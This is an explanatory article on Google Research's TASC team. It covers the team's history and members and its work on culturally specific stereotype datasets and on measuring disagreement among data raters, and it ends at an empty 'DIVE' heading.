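# Google Research's Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC) team

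## What the team is, who has worked in it and where it sits in Google

Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC) is a team in Google Research. Its members study how AI systems work for people in different societies, how the systems portray those people, and how they affect communities. Some members are computer scientists, and others come from sociology, urban studies or communication. In much of their published work, they collect stereotypes country by country, measure disagreement among the people who label data for AI, or test AI systems' knowledge of particular cultures and how well the systems depict them.

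Lauren Wilcox led the team in April 2023, when it published its fullest public account of itself, *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Wilcox, 2023). Wilcox argued that no single discipline is enough to understand the social effects of machine learning, and that communities are experts in their own context. If Google takes the second point seriously, the people a system describes help decide what counts as a failure, which developers could otherwise settle among themselves.

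### Basic terms

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other content on request. Examples include the model behind Google's chatbot Gemini and text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions. Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule is easy to write for arithmetic, but a person has to judge whether a reply is offensive. Researchers call the people they pay or recruit to do this raters, or annotators. Raters also label training data, so their opinions can affect both how a model is trained and how it is evaluated. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025) warn in *Building AI for the pluralistic society* that developers who keep only the majority's label can lose real differences of view between social groups.

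Sociotechnical evaluation tests a system together with the people, institutions and settings it is used in, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures only its outputs. For example, Rida Qadri's Google Research staff page describes an eight-week project in which Qadri and colleagues brought together artists, art historians and curators to experiment with generative AI for art from the Persian Gulf. The artists developed "hacks" to adapt the tools to local needs. Testing with a fixed list of prompts could hardly have revealed these workarounds, though it might have revealed poor images.

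Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, or from its leaving the group out. Allocative harm comes from denying people something, as when a lending model turns down good applicants from one minority. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby, a sociologist on the team, and colleagues, includes both in a scheme of five classes, along with quality-of-service harm (a product works worse for some people), interpersonal harm (such as abuse that technology makes easier) and harm to society at large. Wilcox's post names two forms of representational harm, stereotypes and erasure. Remi Denton and colleagues encountered stereotypes in eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, summarized in Google Research's *Remi Denton*, which found that the text-to-image models of the time kept returning the same reductive archetypes for different disabilities.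 No participant had lost a service, so a test for lost services alone would have missed this harm.

### Origin and leadership

TASC grew out of People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google group that studies how people and AI systems interact. Wilcox joined PAIR in the summer of 2021 and co-led it under its director, Meredith Ringel Morris. Morris, in a biography at Stanford, places PAIR inside Google Research's Responsible AI organization. In a CV, Wilcox dates TASC's "graduation" from PAIR to the last quarter of 2022. The CV gives two start dates for Wilcox's own role, January and November 2022, and notes that the job overlapped with the PAIR post. TASC probably began as a group within PAIR and became a separate team that autumn, though Wilcox does not say so explicitly. Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights*, a list of posts, has separate posts for TASC in April 2023 and PAIR in May.

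PAIR was TASC's parent organization, but not all of TASC's members came from it. Denton was on Google's Ethical AI team in 2021, according to Mozilla Festival (2021), where they spoke. Mark Díaz came from the same team, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Mark Díaz*. Their earlier subject, how social bias gets into datasets, became a large part of TASC's work.

In the April 2023 post, Wilcox divided the work into two themes. "Culture, communities, & AI" covered research on attitudes to AI, fairness tests focused on the global south, workshops on cross-cultural questions in language technology, and better measures of bias against queer and non-binary people. "Enabling Responsible AI throughout the development lifecycle" was about how developers work. Under this theme, the team had released the Data Cards Playbook, a guide to documenting the essential facts about a dataset and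 its appropriate uses, and frameworks for recording how raters worked. Wilcox also placed research on rater disagreement here, as a matter of sound data practice. Two years later, Davani and Prabhakaran presented the same research as a question about pluralism and about which humans an AI system should learn from.

Wilcox also promised structures for "community engagement within industry AI research". Some of the team's later work suggests that this is hard to do. Denton, Eric Corbett and Wilcox co-wrote a 2025 study based on design workshops with 18 people from community nonprofits that had collaborated with technology companies. The participants described clashes of organizational norms and difficult project relationships, which the researchers attributed partly to power. The finding is awkward for a team that works through such partnerships, and the team deserves credit for publishing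 it.

Wilcox says in the CV that the team had "17+" researchers. The April 2023 post thanks 15 people by name, but it lists only team members who contributed to the post, so the list is partial. Including Wilcox brings the count to 16, which is roughly consistent with the CV.

Wilcox left in September 2023 to run eBay's Office of Responsible AI. Two undated sources later list Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, one of the 15, as a co-lead. *Culture as a Lens on Responsible AI*, a talk notice, gives his rank as Staff Research Scientist, while *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, a Tech Policy Press profile, gives it as Senior Staff Research Scientist. Google's blog still listed him at the lower rank in February 2025, so the profile is probably later than that. Neither source names his fellow co-lead or co-leads.

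### Staff and their subjects

Prabhakaran trained in computer science and received his doctorate from Columbia in 2015. His Google Research page, *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, describes research that combines language processing with social science methods to study subjects such as racial disparities in policing, incivility at work and online abuse. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, his co-author on the 2025 post, uses moral psychology to explain why raters disagree. Sunipa Dev also has a technical background. The personal website *Sunipa Dev* describes a doctorate at the University of Utah on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words, followed by a fellowship at UCLA. At Google, Dev has led work on stereotype datasets and, in 2026, on a framework for measuring what the team calls cultural intelligence.

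Unusually for a critic of image generators, Denton has built them. Denton took a doctorate at New York University on generative models of images and video, and now studies the social and cultural effects of such models, with particular attention to data and representational harm.

Qadri came from outside computer science departments. Stanford PACS's *Rida Qadri* lists a doctorate from MIT in computational urban science and research on how transport apps fail workers outside the West. In Jakarta, she compared what drivers knew with a ride platform's view of the city, which showed them as interchangeable dots on a map. Her 2023 study of text-to-image models in South Asia took a similar approach. People from the region examined the pictures, and Qadri and her colleagues concluded that the models could reproduce an outsider's gaze.

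Shelby holds a doctorate in the sociology of science and technology from Georgia Tech, according to The Conversation. Much of her recent work has little to do with national culture. Google Research's page *Renee Shelby* lists studies of online scams, humanlike AI and sexual abuse through fabricated images. For one study, Shelby and colleagues surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about sexualized deepfakes. Respondents strongly condemned the practice, though they knew little about the technology, and judged images made only for private use less harshly than images meant for distribution. Her work also includes the Responsible AI Measures Dataset of 2025, which gathers 791 ways of measuring an AI system's ethical qualities from 257 publications so that other researchers can compare them.

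The team includes both Mark Díaz and Fernando Diaz. Mark Díaz has a doctorate from Northwestern's joint program in computer science and communication, where he studied age-related bias in software that classifies the sentiment of a text. He mainly studies data annotation and the social roots of disagreement among raters. His Google Research page, *Mark Díaz*, also shows a newer interest in AI that seems human. A 2026 study on that page, written with Corbett, used focus groups with 30 technology workers in six kinds of job. The workers had no shared understanding of what "humanlike" means, which makes the risks harder to manage. Fernando Diaz works on search engines and recommender systems, and on how music recommendation affects culture over the long run. He has been an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon since September 2023 but also lists a current post at Google Research (Diaz, 2026),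 so, unlike Wilcox, he has not left.

The others Wilcox thanked were Michael Madaio, Shivani Kapania, Ding Wang, Andrew Zaldivar, Cynthia Bennett and Shaun Kane. The first four wrote a paper with Wilcox, Qadri and Denton on how practitioners learn responsible AI on the job. In 2024 it won a best paper award at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Wilcox is the only team member whose full departure from Google is clearly documented. The only staff list Google has published for the team dates from April 2023, so others may have left or joined since then.

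### Where the team sits in Google

At the start of 2023, TASC belonged to Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, an organization within Google Research whose vice president was Marian Croak (Croak, 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*). Wilcox thanked Croak for comments on the April post.

A year later Google reorganized its research. In April 2024 Pichai, the chief executive, announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that Responsible AI teams in Research would move to Google DeepMind, the division that builds the company's main models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google Research would have Yossi Matias as its dedicated leader, under the senior vice president James Manyika, and its mandate would include "applied science and society". TASC appears to fit both the description of the teams that were moving and the mandate of Google Research.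 Pichai named no individual teams, so the note doesn't establish where TASC went.

Later evidence suggests that the team is in Google Research. Davani and Prabhakaran published on the Google Research blog in February 2025, ten months after the announcement. Fernando Diaz's CV of March 2026 lists Google Research as a current employer, and members still gave it as their affiliation on papers that month. Google's research site lists 2026 work by Denton and Qadri. None of this proves where the team reports, since an affiliation on a paper can outlast a change of manager. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google exempted TASC from the move, split it, or carried out the move and later reversed it.

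Dev's personal website, in text that seems to date from 2025, describes Dev as working at Google Research "within the Future of AI and Society organization". That could be a new name for Croak's old organization, or a different unit in the part of the company that Manyika oversees. Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, describes his remit as "research, labs, technology and society", which is consistent with either possibility. Google Research's *Responsible AI* page, still online in August 2026, uses the organization's old name and does not mention TASC. The omission is weak evidence, because the page looks neglected and the latest dated paper among its featured publications is from 2022.

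The team's members are still at work, often together, but it is unclear whether Google still calls them TASC. It probably did in 2025, if the inference from Prabhakaran's change of rank is right. The best evidence for 2026 is Mark Díaz's staff page, which places him in "the Technology, AI, Society, and Culture (TASC) team in Responsible AI" above a list that includes a paper from that year. However, staff biographies can be out of date. Prabhakaran's page on the same site lists him simply as a Research Scientist and omits TASC, years after both details changed.

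TASC is also separate from the AI responsibility team of about 90 people that Google planned to move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September 2026, as DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

### Influence on Google's products

Most of the claims about influence come from people with a stake in them. In the CV, Wilcox reports "key contributions" to a community testing program for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, and says the team's research "directly shaped Google's AI safety evaluation practices". Wilcox was in a position to know, but people present their achievements favorably in CVs, and Wilcox doesn't specify there what the community testers found or what Google changed in response.

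Dev and colleagues began publishing the SeeGULL stereotype datasets in 2023. Innovators Under 35's award profile, *Sunipa Dev* (2025), states that Google already uses them to evaluate whether its language models avoid reproducing harmful stereotypes, but it does not identify the models or give any scores. According to Dev, Google also contributed Dev's evaluation datasets to MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared benchmarks, which would make the work available to Google's competitors.

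Dev's publication list includes the technical papers for PaLM and PaLM 2, two generations of Google language model that preceded Gemini. At least one member of the team therefore worked on the models or their evaluation, which readers can check without relying on anyone's account of their own importance. But authorship doesn't show that a product behaves differently because of TASC. To show that, Google would have to publish a model's results before and after a change prompted by the team's findings, and none of these accounts contains such a comparison.

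## How the team collects stereotypes outside the West

Researchers who test a language model for prejudice must first choose which prejudices to look for. For years most looked for American ones, especially those about race and gender. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) argued in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* that such tests miss much of what matters in India. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language.) Prabhakaran was a co-author, and he and Dev have worked on every stereotype collection described below.

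### What American tests miss in India

Bhatt and colleagues list six axes of disparity, the lines along which a society treats people unequally. They class two as specific to India: caste, an inherited social rank, and region, which in India often implies a language and an ethnic group. The other four are gender, religion, disability, and gender identity together with sexual orientation, which exist everywhere but take local forms. For example, Christians are typically the majority in Western countries but make up 2.3% of India's population, so a test that assumes Christians are the secure group would be wrong in India.

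To see whether models had learned Indian prejudices, the researchers took sentences from Indian news and magazines and swapped one identity word for another. They ran each version through a popular sentiment classifier, a program that scores text as positive or negative. Scores fell for "Dalit", "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes) and "Muslim", and rose for "Jain" and "Christian". Scores also fell for "Hindu", the majority religion, so they did not simply match India's social hierarchy.

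The clearest evidence that imported bias tests can mislead developers came from personal names. The researchers measured how strongly two models with the same architecture associated particular words with male or female names. One was multilingual BERT, and the other was MuRIL, which was built for India and trained on extra Indian data. MuRIL seemed less biased than multilingual BERT when tested with 300 American names, but it showed more gender stereotyping when tested with 300 Indian names.

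Bhatt and colleagues also built a small stereotype dataset. They paired identity words with jobs and traits, kept the pairs that occurred together in Indian news text, and asked six Indian raters which were widely held stereotypes. All six recognized the idea that Tamils are mathematicians, but three or more raters recognized only 15 of 2,556 pairs about regions and 52 of 1,296 about religions. Pairs that more raters recognized generally appeared more often in Wikipedia and the news text, and the two models were more likely to complete sentences with them.

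The researchers tried to do the same for caste and gender identity but could not get reliable data. They suspected that the raters did not know enough about the lives of people in those groups. This was a serious gap because the paper had put so much emphasis on caste.

### SeeGULL

Six raters cannot cover the world's stereotypes, so in *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) looked for a method that could. Language models pick up stereotypes from their training text. This is normally a problem, but the researchers used it to generate candidate stereotypes cheaply for people to check.

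The team began with 100 known pairs of a nationality and an attribute, which served as seeds. Thirty came from StereoSet, a dataset written by American crowd workers, and 70 from a 1951 UNESCO study in which people from eight Western countries described various nations. All 100 seeds therefore reflect Western views, although the collection was meant to go beyond them. The researchers chose separate seeds for Indian and US states.

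The researchers prompted three language models (PaLM, GPT-3 and T0) with two seeds at a time and let each model continue the list. After "German, practical" and "British, domineering", for instance, the output included "Japanese, hardworking". Two seeds per prompt produced a wider range of attributes than one, three, four or five. After removing duplicates and noise, the researchers had 80,977 candidate stereotypes.

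Many of these were meaningless, so the researchers ranked them by a salience score:

salience = tf(attribute, country) × idf(attribute, region)

The first term rises with how often the models attached the attribute to that country, and the second with how rare the attribute is across the region, so a word the models applied to everyone scores low. The top 1,000 candidates from each of eight world regions went to raters.

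Three raters who lived in the region said whether they knew each pair as a common opinion in society, regardless of their own views. For every region except North America, three more people who identified with the region but lived in North America also judged each pair. Other raters scored how offensive each of the 1,800 most common attributes would be as a generalization about a group, from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive).

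The models generated the pair "Nepalese, mountaineers" with a salience score of 1.73, which was low compared with 16.1 for "Italian, gangsters" but high enough for the pair to be sent to raters. None of the three raters in South Asia recognized it as a stereotype, while two of the three in North America did. The published dataset gives it an offensiveness score of −1, which marks it as harmless.

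SeeGULL contains 7,750 such pairs about 179 identity groups in 178 countries, and also covers 50 US states and 31 Indian states and territories. That total includes every pair that at least one rater recognized, while all three agreed on 1,171, about 15%. Jha and colleagues released the individual judgments so that users can set their own threshold, in line with the team's research on rater disagreement.

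The regional checks are less thorough than these totals suggest. There were 89 raters in 16 countries. The only three in sub-Saharan Africa were in Kenya, and they had to judge stereotypes about Togo, Nigeria and everywhere else in the region. All the raters in South Asia lived in India, so nobody in Nepal judged the pair about Nepalis. In the main text, Jha and colleagues say the offensiveness raters were in North America, but in an appendix they say India. The location matters to their conclusion that sub-Saharan Africans face the most offensive stereotypes, because people in different places take offense at different things.

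The researchers tested models with the SeeGULL dataset by giving them two sentences and asking whether one followed from the other. If a seductive person bought a coat, an Italian may or may not have bought one, so a model that infers that one did is relying on a stereotype. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, made this mistake on 21.5% of the SeeGULL items and on about 10% of the items from each of two older datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. On random pairs, which served as a control, the rate was 3.5%. ELMo, an older model, failed on 42.7% of the SeeGULL items but also on 36% of the random ones, so most of its errors probably had little to do with stereotypes.

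Nationality is a rough proxy for culture, though. "Nigerian" puts Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba people in one group, and Nigerians have quite different stereotypes about each. Jha and colleagues accept that geographic identity overlaps with religion and race and that a person can identify with several places. They call the dataset a first step and say the method would extend to other kinds of identity.

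### Asking people directly

Dev, Goyal and colleagues raised another objection from inside the team in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023). Raters can only accept or reject the stereotypes they are shown, so they never see one that is missing from the model's training text. Jha and colleagues had already partly conceded this, writing that their method should complement work with communities and could not replace it.

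Dev and colleagues surveyed students at Indian public universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged groups. They chose urban and suburban campuses in the north, south, east and west of the country and asked each student for five to 15 stereotypes in English. The 655 valid responses became SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes. It has about 500 identity terms missing from SeeGULL and the 2022 Indian dataset, which together had 27 for India. Even for the 17 state identities already in those datasets, the students added more than 140 stereotypes to the existing 33. At least 121 entries are about caste, the subject on which the 2022 effort had failed.

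SPICE also records where each answer came from. For example, all 24 students who associated Gujaratis with business were in western India, a pattern that a single national list would not show.

Some of the stereotypes the survey added were missing from the web, but others were not, so the survey doesn't quite prove that models can offer only what is already online. Dev and colleagues found several of the students' pairs in Wikipedia, including "Kshatriya" (a caste category) and "warrior", which appear together in 31 sentences. SeeGULL probably lacks that pair because Jha and colleagues prompted for nationalities and states but never for castes.

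The students did not represent India as a whole either. More than 92% were between 18 and 24, and only 6% identified as Scheduled Castes and 4% as Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for two of the most marginalized groups. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that writing in English excludes many people, since English in India is often associated with privilege. They also left out the northeast, whose people face particular discrimination.

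Another weakness of surveys is that people keep repeating the best-known stereotypes. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) designed software to collect less familiar ones. Ivetta is at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and Dev and Prabhakaran were co-authors. Eighty-three people from 15 countries took part, either at a workshop or in an online hackathon. Each saw a nationality paired with an attribute, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could then add a new attribute for that nationality or another nationality for that attribute. The software immediately added these new pairs to the pool for other participants to rate, and favored pairs about a participant's own country or its neighbors.

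The result was 4,789 pairs, about half in Spanish and half in English. None are in Portuguese, which is a strange omission for a dataset about Latin America. Ivetta and colleagues calculate that about 30% of the concepts in LACES have no close match in five other datasets, compared with 20% for SeeGULL. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper reports 842 attributes in total in one place and 1,650 unique attributes in another.

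They also found a problem with relying on insiders. Participants rated negative attributes of their own country as less well known than positive ones, with averages of 3.51 and 4.27 on a five-point scale. The difference was tiny for other countries. If SeeGULL's regional raters did the same, they may not have reported some of the most hurtful stereotypes.

A later version of the paper includes tests of newer models. The questions ask which country goes with an attribute, and the unbiased answer is "unknown". The score is

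bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × b/m − 1)

where m is the number of answers other than "unknown" and b is how many of those match the stereotype. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 on LACES, 0.12 on SeeGULL and 0.02 on BBQ, an English-language benchmark centered on the US. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.52, 0.20 and 0.02. Ivetta and colleagues conclude that current methods for reducing bias work poorly on regional material. When they asked the models to remove bias from their first answers, the scores on LACES fell by 54%, against an average of 76% across the benchmarks.

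The largest category in LACES is food and cooking, and one entry links Chile with piscola, a drink. A model that makes the same link has learned something about Chile, but the scoring treats this as bias, so the high scores probably mix prejudice with ordinary cultural knowledge. Ivetta and colleagues also describe groups only by country, which they acknowledge can hide minorities within each one.

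*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), an African stereotype dataset, contains 3,534 English entries, more than half of them about ethnic groups in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers worked with two African organizations, Mantaray Africa and RAIN Africa, to interview 410 people by telephone, at least 100 in each country, with quotas for the main ethnic groups. They chose the telephone because mobile data is expensive, many keyboards lack the characters that local languages need, and much of the region's culture is oral. Interviewers spoke each person's preferred language, and participants rated how offensive and how common the stereotypes they gave were.

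The dataset also has 3,206 entries in 15 African languages. Most of these, apart from the Swahili entries, were translated from English notes. Many interviewers spoke a language fluently but could not write it well, so they took notes in English, and professional linguists translated them back. Interviewers noticed that insults often became milder in English, and a translator working from the English notes could hardly restore their original force.

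Earlier resources contained very little of this material. StereoSet covers seven African nationalities, all described by Americans. Mukul Bhutani, Dev, Prabhakaran and others published SeeGULL Multilingual in 2024 to extend the SeeGULL approach beyond English, and it includes Swahili as spoken in Kenya. Verma and colleagues found that only four identity terms in their own Swahili data also appeared in SeeGULL Multilingual, while 168 were new.

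They then ran the sentence test on six models, including three from late 2025. On the Kenyan items in English, Gemini 3 Pro made the stereotyped inference 36.2% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 28.5% and GPT-5.1 22.0%. For South Africa the rates were 16.0%, 12.1% and 4.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 in all four countries, so newer models do not necessarily stereotype less. The rate was higher in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, including every one for Ghana and Nigeria. Verma and colleagues nevertheless emphasize that the English rate was often higher, and suggest that models handle the local languages too poorly to give meaningful answers. They also give no rate for random pairs, the control that had proved useful with ELMo, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors are stereotypes and how many are other mistakes.

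A public list of thousands of stereotypes, labeled by target and graded for offensiveness, could help someone write abuse. Verma and colleagues state in their dataset's data card that people should use the data only to evaluate and improve models, but they have no obvious way to enforce this condition. A company could also misuse a list by treating a good score as proof that its model is fair. SeeGULL, SPICE and SAFARI all warn against this, and their warning is easier to back up than the usage condition because anyone can cite the documented gaps in each dataset.

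### From words to pictures

In *ViSAGe* (2024), Jha, Prabhakaran, Denton, Qadri and colleagues applied SeeGULL to text-to-image models. They first had to discard attributes that a picture cannot show, such as "kind". Three raters reviewed 1,994 attributes, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three considered visible, such as "sombrero".

The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to make 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities from neutral prompts like "a photo of" a person of that nationality. For each picture, raters saw an equal mix of visible stereotypes about the nationality and other visible attributes, and marked the ones they could find. The raters did not know which nationality the picture was meant to show. This produced judgments on 40,057 combinations of picture and attribute.

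On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the others, and for Nigerians they were 27 times as likely. The researchers then asked for pictures of people who did not fit the stereotype and measured how similar the pictures were. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default picture was closer to the stereotyped version than to the alternative. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like pictures of a poor one, whereas rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. Jha and colleagues call this "stereotypical pull", and it was stronger for countries in the global south.

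The threefold figure needs some caution. Raters often marked "dark" for pictures of Sudanese people, and the researchers counted it as a stereotype because SeeGULL lists it. But many Sudanese people do have dark skin, and a model that never showed it would also be inaccurate. The comparison attributes came from lists about other nationalities, so many of them would not belong in an accurate picture. Jha and colleagues respond that they are not calling for the removal of every such attribute, and that developers must decide which ones are harmful in a given use. The result on stereotypical pull is more convincing, because there the model failed to follow an explicit request.

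All the raters lived in the United States, unlike the participants in Qadri's study of South Asian images. The results cover only Stable Diffusion v1.4, an old model from 2022. Jha and colleagues expected other image models to behave similarly but said this would need to be checked.

### The five parts of a stereotype

Each of these datasets has a pair at its core, a group and an attribute. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, argued that a pair leaves out too much, and proposed five parts:

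- The target group, including whether it is marginalized and whether it combines several identities, as "Muslim women" does.
- The attribute, including how offensive it is and whether it can appear in pictures as well as words.
- The relationship between the two, including how common the association is, whether it has a statistical basis and what harm it does. "Bossy" is a mild insult in general and a more damaging one about women at work.
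- The perceiving group, meaning the people who hold the belief.
- The context, including the time, the place and the stereotype's origin. "Protestant" was a derogatory word in the 1500s.

The perceiving group is the part that researchers most often omit. *StereoDetect* (2025) defines a stereotype by its target, relation, attribute and context, without the perceiver. Under that definition, the disagreement over "Nepalese, mountaineers" would look like noise. Including the perceiver shows that some people of South Asian background in North America know the stereotype and that the raters in India did not.

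Davani and colleagues tried the framework on roughly 20 entries from each of five datasets. They could fill in the perceivers' region from SeeGULL and SPICE, but only as "US" from CrowS-Pairs, and not at all from a dataset of stereotypes drawn from language models. They recommend storing the full structure as a knowledge graph, a database built around the links between items, but admit that this is expensive to maintain and that no description of context will be complete. They did not test whether using the framework instead of pairs helps people find more harm in a model or fix it better.

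SAFARI, published a year later, includes a country, a type of identity, and ratings for offensiveness and prevalence in each entry. However, the ratings come from the person who offered the stereotype, so a score for a Ghanaian entry, for example, may reflect only one person's opinion.

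## How the team measures disagreement among raters

When raters disagree about an item, developers usually keep the label that most raters chose. Members of the team have argued against this since at least 2021 for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, because the answer can depend on who does the rating, as SeeGULL's regional raters showed.

### What a majority vote discards

In an invented example, six people in group A and three in group B judge whether four comments are offensive. Each average is the share of the group that said "offensive".

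| Invented comment | Group A average | Group B average | Votes for "offensive" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at group B's expense | 0.17 | 1.00 | 4 of 9 | Not offensive |
| Insult that only group B recognizes | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 9 | Not offensive |
| Threat of violence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | Offensive |
| Group B slang that outsiders take for a slur | 0.83 | 0.00 | 5 of 9 | Offensive |

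The majority label matches group A's usual view on all four comments and group B's on only one. Group B's raters are unanimous on each comment, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they differ from group A. A model trained on the last column would still learn nothing about their view. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change the labels.

Majority labels can also contradict each other, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran pointed out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). Two sentences containing the same phrase may go to different groups of raters. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, the model receives opposite labels for similar content, even though every rater was consistent. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that majority votes typically default to a Western, white, male perspective.

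### Predicting each rater separately

Davani, then at the University of Southern California, and colleagues built a model that learns from each rater's individual labels. BERT, an early language model, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. Training counts errors only for the raters who labeled the sentence, but it also adjusts the shared BERT layers, so what the model learns from one rater helps it predict other raters' labels. Developers can combine the predicted labels or keep them separate.

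The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The researchers took a majority vote of the new model's predictions to compare it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels. The new model scored 59.5 on F1, and the ordinary model scored 57.3. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that were flagged). Precision rose from 49.5 to 59.0, but recall fell from 68.8 to 60.0. The new model therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech, which some platforms would not accept. It took 22.3 minutes to train, about two minutes longer than the ordinary model.

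Results were weaker on a second dataset of Reddit posts that 82 raters had labeled for emotions. The new model beat ordinary training on two of six emotions, and on four when the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by multiplying the share of raters it predicted would say yes by the share it predicted would say no, which gives a number from 0 to 0.25. On the Gab posts, this number matched real disagreement more closely than two standard measures did. It averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when the model got the label right, so a platform could send the uncertain cases to a human moderator.

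None of this protects a minority if developers take a majority vote at the end. Even if a model predicted all nine invented raters perfectly, a vote on its predictions would return the same four labels as before. Davani and colleagues warn that reweighting the raters to predict the majority better could marginalize dissenters even further. A separate layer for each rater also becomes impractical with thousands of raters, so Davani and colleagues suggested grouping raters who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this approach.

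### Agreement within and across groups

Before grouping raters by age, gender or ethnicity, researchers need to know whether their disagreements follow those lines. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a group association index, or GAI:

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A value near 1 means that members of the group agree with each other about as much as with outsiders. A value above 1 means they agree more with each other. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group contains people with quite different views.

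The formula works with various measures of agreement, the simplest being the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer. In the invented example, two members of group B always agree, while a member of B and a member of A agree a third of the time, so group B's GAI is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3. For their main results, Prabhakaran and colleagues used measures that correct for chance. Within a group they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Between groups they used a similar measure. They then shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times to check whether random groups would score as high or as low as the real ones.

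Because GAI is a ratio, a group can score high even when its members agree little. In data on offensive comments, raters over 50 in the Sinosphere (the researchers' name for a group of East Asian countries) scored 2.2. Their agreement with each other was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.06. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the index also can't distinguish a sincere difference of view from poor training in one pool of raters.

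### Chatbot safety: DICES

Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item. The dataset's conversations, of up to five turns, came from people trying to provoke LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. Collaborators included Alex Taylor of City, University of London, and Greg Serapio-García of Cambridge.

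The dataset has two parts. In the first, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the second, 123 raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. Raters in the second part answered 16 detailed safety questions, and one "yes" was enough to count a conversation as unsafe.

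A Google safety expert also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A company that recruits a diverse pool and then takes a majority vote may therefore apply a more permissive standard than its own experts would.

When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GAI to the 350 conversations, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Combining gender with ethnicity gave clearer results. White men had the highest value, 1.26, because they favored "safe" by nearly three to one. A group with a high GAI is therefore distinctive, but not necessarily marginalized. Asian women had the lowest value, 0.54, so an average of their ratings would describe few of them well.

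Other researchers later included the 990 conversations in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries: D3CODE

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues looked beyond the United States and India. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions, and each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Raters also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. One co-author, Dylan Baker, was at the independent Distributed AI Research Institute.

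Regions differed most over comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. A majority of raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region or the Sinosphere. The labels in a dataset would therefore depend on where its raters live. The differences are probably smaller for everyday comments, because the researchers chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about.

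Region explained only part of the disagreement. GAI was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but 1.04 for the Indian region and 1.00 for the Sinosphere, where it made no significant difference. The researchers also grouped raters into six clusters by moral values. One cluster had a GAI of 1.46, higher than any region's, and another had a GAI of 0.75. People in the same country can judge a comment differently because they hold different values, but shared values did not reliably produce agreement.

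Davani and colleagues cite Matthias Orlikowski and others, who extended the 2021 model to demographic groups and then argued against modeling groups at all. Their paper's title uses the term "ecological fallacy", the error of assuming that individuals share the traits of their group. The team's own figures support the warning, but developers can still use demographics to recruit people whose views are missing, without assuming that each recruit speaks for a group.

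All the comments were in English, and raters had to read English well, which excluded most people in many of the countries. The researchers also did not analyze divisions specific to one region, such as caste.

### Harmful images: DIVE

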